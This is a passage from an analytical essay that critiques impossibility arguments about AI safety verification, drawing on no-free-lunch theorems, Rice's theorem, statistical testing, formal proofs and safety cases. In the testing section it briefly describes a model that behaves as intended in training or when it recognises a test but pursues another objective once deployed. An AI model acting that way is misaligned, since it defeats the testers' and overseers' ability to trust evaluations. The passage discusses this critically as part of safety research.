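A shift of distance d changes each of the probabilities in the integral by at most d, so it changes the average by at most d. A system that averages 0.90 still averages at least 0.89 after a shift of distance 0.01. It may fall below a pass mark of 0.895, but it is almost as good as before.

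Another theorem in the paper, about robustness, has a similar flaw. The robustness condition allows performance to drop on a share δ of tasks, but the proof counts a drop on any share, however small, as a violation, so it works only if δ is zero.

Safety can nevertheless be more fragile than average performance. If a system causes a disaster in one task in a million, a shift of 0.1% can raise that rate to about one in a thousand while hardly changing the average score. Total variation distance can also be large when a change looks small. If someone slightly alters every photograph in a collection, the old and new collections may have no image in common, which makes the distance 1, its maximum. The bound then guarantees nothing, and adversarial examples show how badly a classifier can do.

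### Undecidability

Majumdar's third argument relies on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. By this theorem, if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for *every* program, whether it has that property.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a gatekeeper who must decide from a program's code whether it will ever "open the safe", meaning perform a forbidden operation. One program looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when the paper appeared in November 2026. A gatekeeper who could judge all programs of this kind could also determine whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that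 no program can do that.

For any gatekeeper who never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the gatekeeper fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A certificate would make the program unsafe, so the gatekeeper can't issue one, and the program never opens the safe.

This has the same form as the existence version, since the troublesome program depends on the gatekeeper. But the existence version is about a learner with too little data, while the gatekeeper has the complete code and unlimited time. The gatekeeper argument also doesn't involve a prior, an average or unseen inputs. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) contrasts both the no free lunch theorems and Rice's theorem with its own impossibility result, which is about a specific task.

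Rice's theorem also doesn't quite fit Majumdar's definition. It covers programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's systems have to stay within a budget. With a time limit and a finite list of tasks, one can in principle run the system on every task and count its failures, though this may be hopelessly slow. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must, for some programs, run for about as long as the time limit. If the programs have m bits of memory and no other limit, that can mean around 2^m steps, or about 10³⁰ for m = 100.

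In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) accepts that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to today's language models, which have a fixed context window and finite numerical precision. For these models, Agarwal relies on the fact that checking properties of neural networks is NP-hard. That is a worst-case result, like those in the section on learning from human behaviour, so it doesn't show that a particular network is hard to check.

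The theorems leave two practical options open. A gatekeeper can reject every program it cannot judge. The eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel does this, accepting only extensions it can prove safe, so it also rejects some harmless ones. Alternatively, developers can restrict what they build. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, recommend building AI from components already proved aligned and ensuring that it always halts. In one of their designs, a second program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system then always passes the check, even if the model inside it is badly flawed. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the checking program.

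To see how often the problem arises by chance, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Of those that could be classified, only 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps was enough to detect all the unsafe ones. This is limited reassurance, because an AI trying to get harmful code past a gatekeeper wouldn't write programs at random.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to systems that modify themselves. It grants that one can check a fixed version of a general AI, but argues that no algorithm can establish in advance that the system will still be safe after its next change. It concludes that "only Narrow AI can be certified safe forever". The theorem rules out an algorithm that judges every possible change correctly. Developers could still require a proof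 of safety for each change and block those that lack one. The AI would miss some harmless improvements, but every version that ran would be certified safe.

### Other safety claims based on no free lunch

In *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, Floridi (2025) draws the broader conclusion from Wolpert and Macready's theorem that "absolute generality inevitably sacrifices guaranteed performance on specific tasks" unless one builds in special assumptions. The theorem contains no such trade-off, because a narrow search method does no better than a broad one when averaged over all objective functions, and neither has a performance guarantee.

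Floridi proposes a formula for the trade-off. Let C be 1 minus the system's highest probability of error on any input, and let S be the Kolmogorov complexity of the set of possible inputs plus that of the set of possible outputs. The conjecture is that

C × S ≤ k

for every "sufficiently expressive" system, where k is a constant below 1.

However, S measures how long a description of the inputs has to be, not how varied they are. A short program can describe the set of all possible images with a million pixels, but a random catalogue of a thousand such images needs a very long description. A sorting program proved correct for every list has C = 1. If we allow it only lists from a random catalogue that takes a billion bits to describe, S and C × S are both at least a billion, so narrowing the program's use has made its "scope" enormous. Floridi could reply that a sorting program isn't sufficiently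 expressive, but the paper explains this condition only as excluding trivial devices with very restricted domains, and this domain is vast by the paper's own measure.

Floridi advises regulators to require "quantifiable and manageable risk" instead of perfect safety in open environments such as public roads. The advice is sensible, but experience with cars supports it better than the conjecture does.

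*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy, presents impossibility theorems as "guidelines, reminders, and warnings" for safety researchers. It attributes many limits on induction to no free lunch, but acknowledges that free lunches exist when problems have additional structure. A warning about a real system based on no free lunch therefore needs evidence that this structure is missing.

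*The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that "as AI gets smarter, it becomes exponentially harder to prove it's safe". One result is that if even a single safety rule can't be learned from the training data, the set of safe systems has zero volume among all possible systems, so a system chosen at random would almost certainly be unsafe. But engineers don't choose systems at random. The set of networks in which a certain connection has a strength of exactly zero also has zero volume, yet an engineer can produce such a network by deleting that connection.

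### What testing can guarantee

Majumdar also claims that no finite number of observations can determine whether a system has breadth under every possible task distribution. In the proof, he compares a distribution on which the system meets the condition with one on which it fails too often, and asserts that any test does no better than guessing on such a pair. This doesn't follow. Suppose δ is 5%, and the system never fails under the first distribution but fails on 6% of tasks under the second. A hundred random tasks from the second include at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.94¹⁰⁰, or 99.8%, so a tester who rejects the system after any failure is almost always right. No finite test can reliably distinguish a failure rate just below 5% from one just above it, but that is a weaker claim.

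Testing can give a useful guarantee without assumptions about how the system works. Suppose we draw n tasks independently from the conditions of use and the system fails on none of them. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is just under 5% for p = 0.1% and n = 3,000. So 3,000 tasks without a failure give us 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

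This doesn't conflict with the averaged version of the theorem. The guarantee holds under every prior, including the uniform one, because the tester measures the system's performance directly instead of inferring it from training data. If the labels were patternless, a binary classifier would get about half of the new test cases wrong, and nobody would certify it.

The 95% describes the reliability of the test, and developers can misuse it by testing many versions of a system and selecting one that passes. If they test 100 versions that each fail on 0.1% of tasks, about five will pass by luck, so they need to test the selected version on new tasks. A failure rate of 0.1% may be fine for a spelling checker, but a system that handles a million requests a day could fail a thousand times a day at that rate. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers need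 about three million tasks without a failure.

A test also guarantees little if its tasks differ from those in actual use. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) examines this problem for passively collected data from complex social systems. Unlike the no free lunch theorems, it doesn't assume an "induction-hostile universe", but it still finds limits on what such data can establish. For example, people mostly rate films they chose to watch, so a recommendation system can do well on existing ratings and badly on films its users would never have picked.

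If the conditions of use shift by a distance d after the test, the failure rate is still below 0.1% + d, by the earlier bound on shifts. A shift of 1% raises this limit from 0.1% to 1.1%, and a shift of 50% raises it to 50.1%, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless.

More tests don't help if the system behaves differently when it is being tested. Melo and colleagues describe how a large model might do what its developers want during training but pursue another objective once deployed. If a model can recognise tests, 3,000 successes show only how it behaves when it recognises one. Testers can try to make tests indistinguishable from normal use, or monitor the model during use, but the guarantee depends on how well these measures work.

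### Proofs about programs

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. Agarwal overlooks part of this advantage in arguing that no fast verifier can certify all aligned systems and no others. The main example is a system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is greater than θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give different outputs only for inputs between those values, so a finite set of test inputs can miss the difference. But a verifier with access to the code can read θ and compare it with 0.05. The argument applies only to verifiers that have to treat the system as a black box.

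Having the parameters helps much less with large neural networks, because nobody knows a fast general way to use billions of them to predict what a network will do. One technique, *interval bound propagation*, calculates a range that contains every value each part of the network can take. If x is between 0.5 and 1, for example, 2x is between 1 and 2. The technique never certifies an unsafe network, but it can fail to certify a safe one because its ranges can be too wide. For the same x, it gives x − x a range from −0.5 to 0.5 if it treats the two terms separately, although the answer is always 0.

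Agarwal tried this on a small network with two inputs, which was supposed to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The technique certified the network on up to 49% of this region but was inconclusive for 64% or more. An inconclusive result could mean either that the network is unsafe or that the method is too weak to show it is safe.

Researchers have proved much more about ordinary software, because programmers can write code that is easier to verify. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, among the first major successes. In Anthropic's project to verify 123 software libraries, Claude sometimes found bugs and fixed them before it wrote the proofs. The no free lunch theorems don't limit such proofs, since a proof doesn't generalise from examples. Users don't have to trust Claude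 either, because a separate program checks every step of the proofs.

The statement a proof establishes includes its assumptions. One of Anthropic's results is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. This result doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several threads, and a program without memory errors can still calculate the wrong answer. The proofs certify the libraries, not Claude, whose behaviour is much harder to specify.

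### Guarantees about the outside world

Certifying an AI that acts in the world requires describing the world as well. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose three components for this. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification. They argue that above certain levels of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety to a standard at least as strict as that for other critical systems.

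Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam with a wall 10 metres high. The AI starts opening the gates when the water reaches 8 metres, and they take two hours to open fully. The world model assumes that the water never rises by more than half a metre an hour, and that the fully open gates can always stop it from rising further. These assumptions prove that the water never rises above 9 metres. But in a storm that raised the water by 1.5 metres an hour, it would flow over the wall before the gates were fully open. The proof would still be valid, but it would no longer apply to the dam, because its assumption about how fast the water rises would be false.

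The developers could estimate how often such storms occur. If the estimate is one year in a thousand, and everything else in the model is right, they can guarantee that the dam overflows in at most one year in a thousand. But this estimate comes from past weather, so it depends on an inductive assumption, such as the climate staying roughly the same. The no free lunch theorems apply here because data alone can't justify the world model. According to a comment on *What are the no free lunch theorems*, Dalrymple concludes from them that learning is impractical under worst-case assumptions, so one has to add constraints to get an interesting solution. A world model supplies such constraints and lets people inspect them.

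Where no complete world model exists, developers can write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, which can combine proofs, test results and monitoring plans. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which re-examines the foundations of safety cases for the most capable AI models, cites a template for a "cyber inability argument", which argues that a model lacks the skills for dangerous cyberattacks. This argument relies on the assumption that the testers brought out the model's full abilities. If better instructions or tools would let the model succeed, the conclusion is wrong even though every reported test result is accurate. A reviewer can challenge the assumption by trying to bring out abilities that the testers missed.

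Aviation regulators already plan to tie approval to stated conditions, as Majumdar recommends. According to *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency is developing guidelines that require developers of a machine-learning component to define its *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it is meant to work. For a system that recognises runways, these might include daylight and a minimum visibility. The evidence of safety would then apply only to those conditions, so the aircraft would need another way to land in fog.
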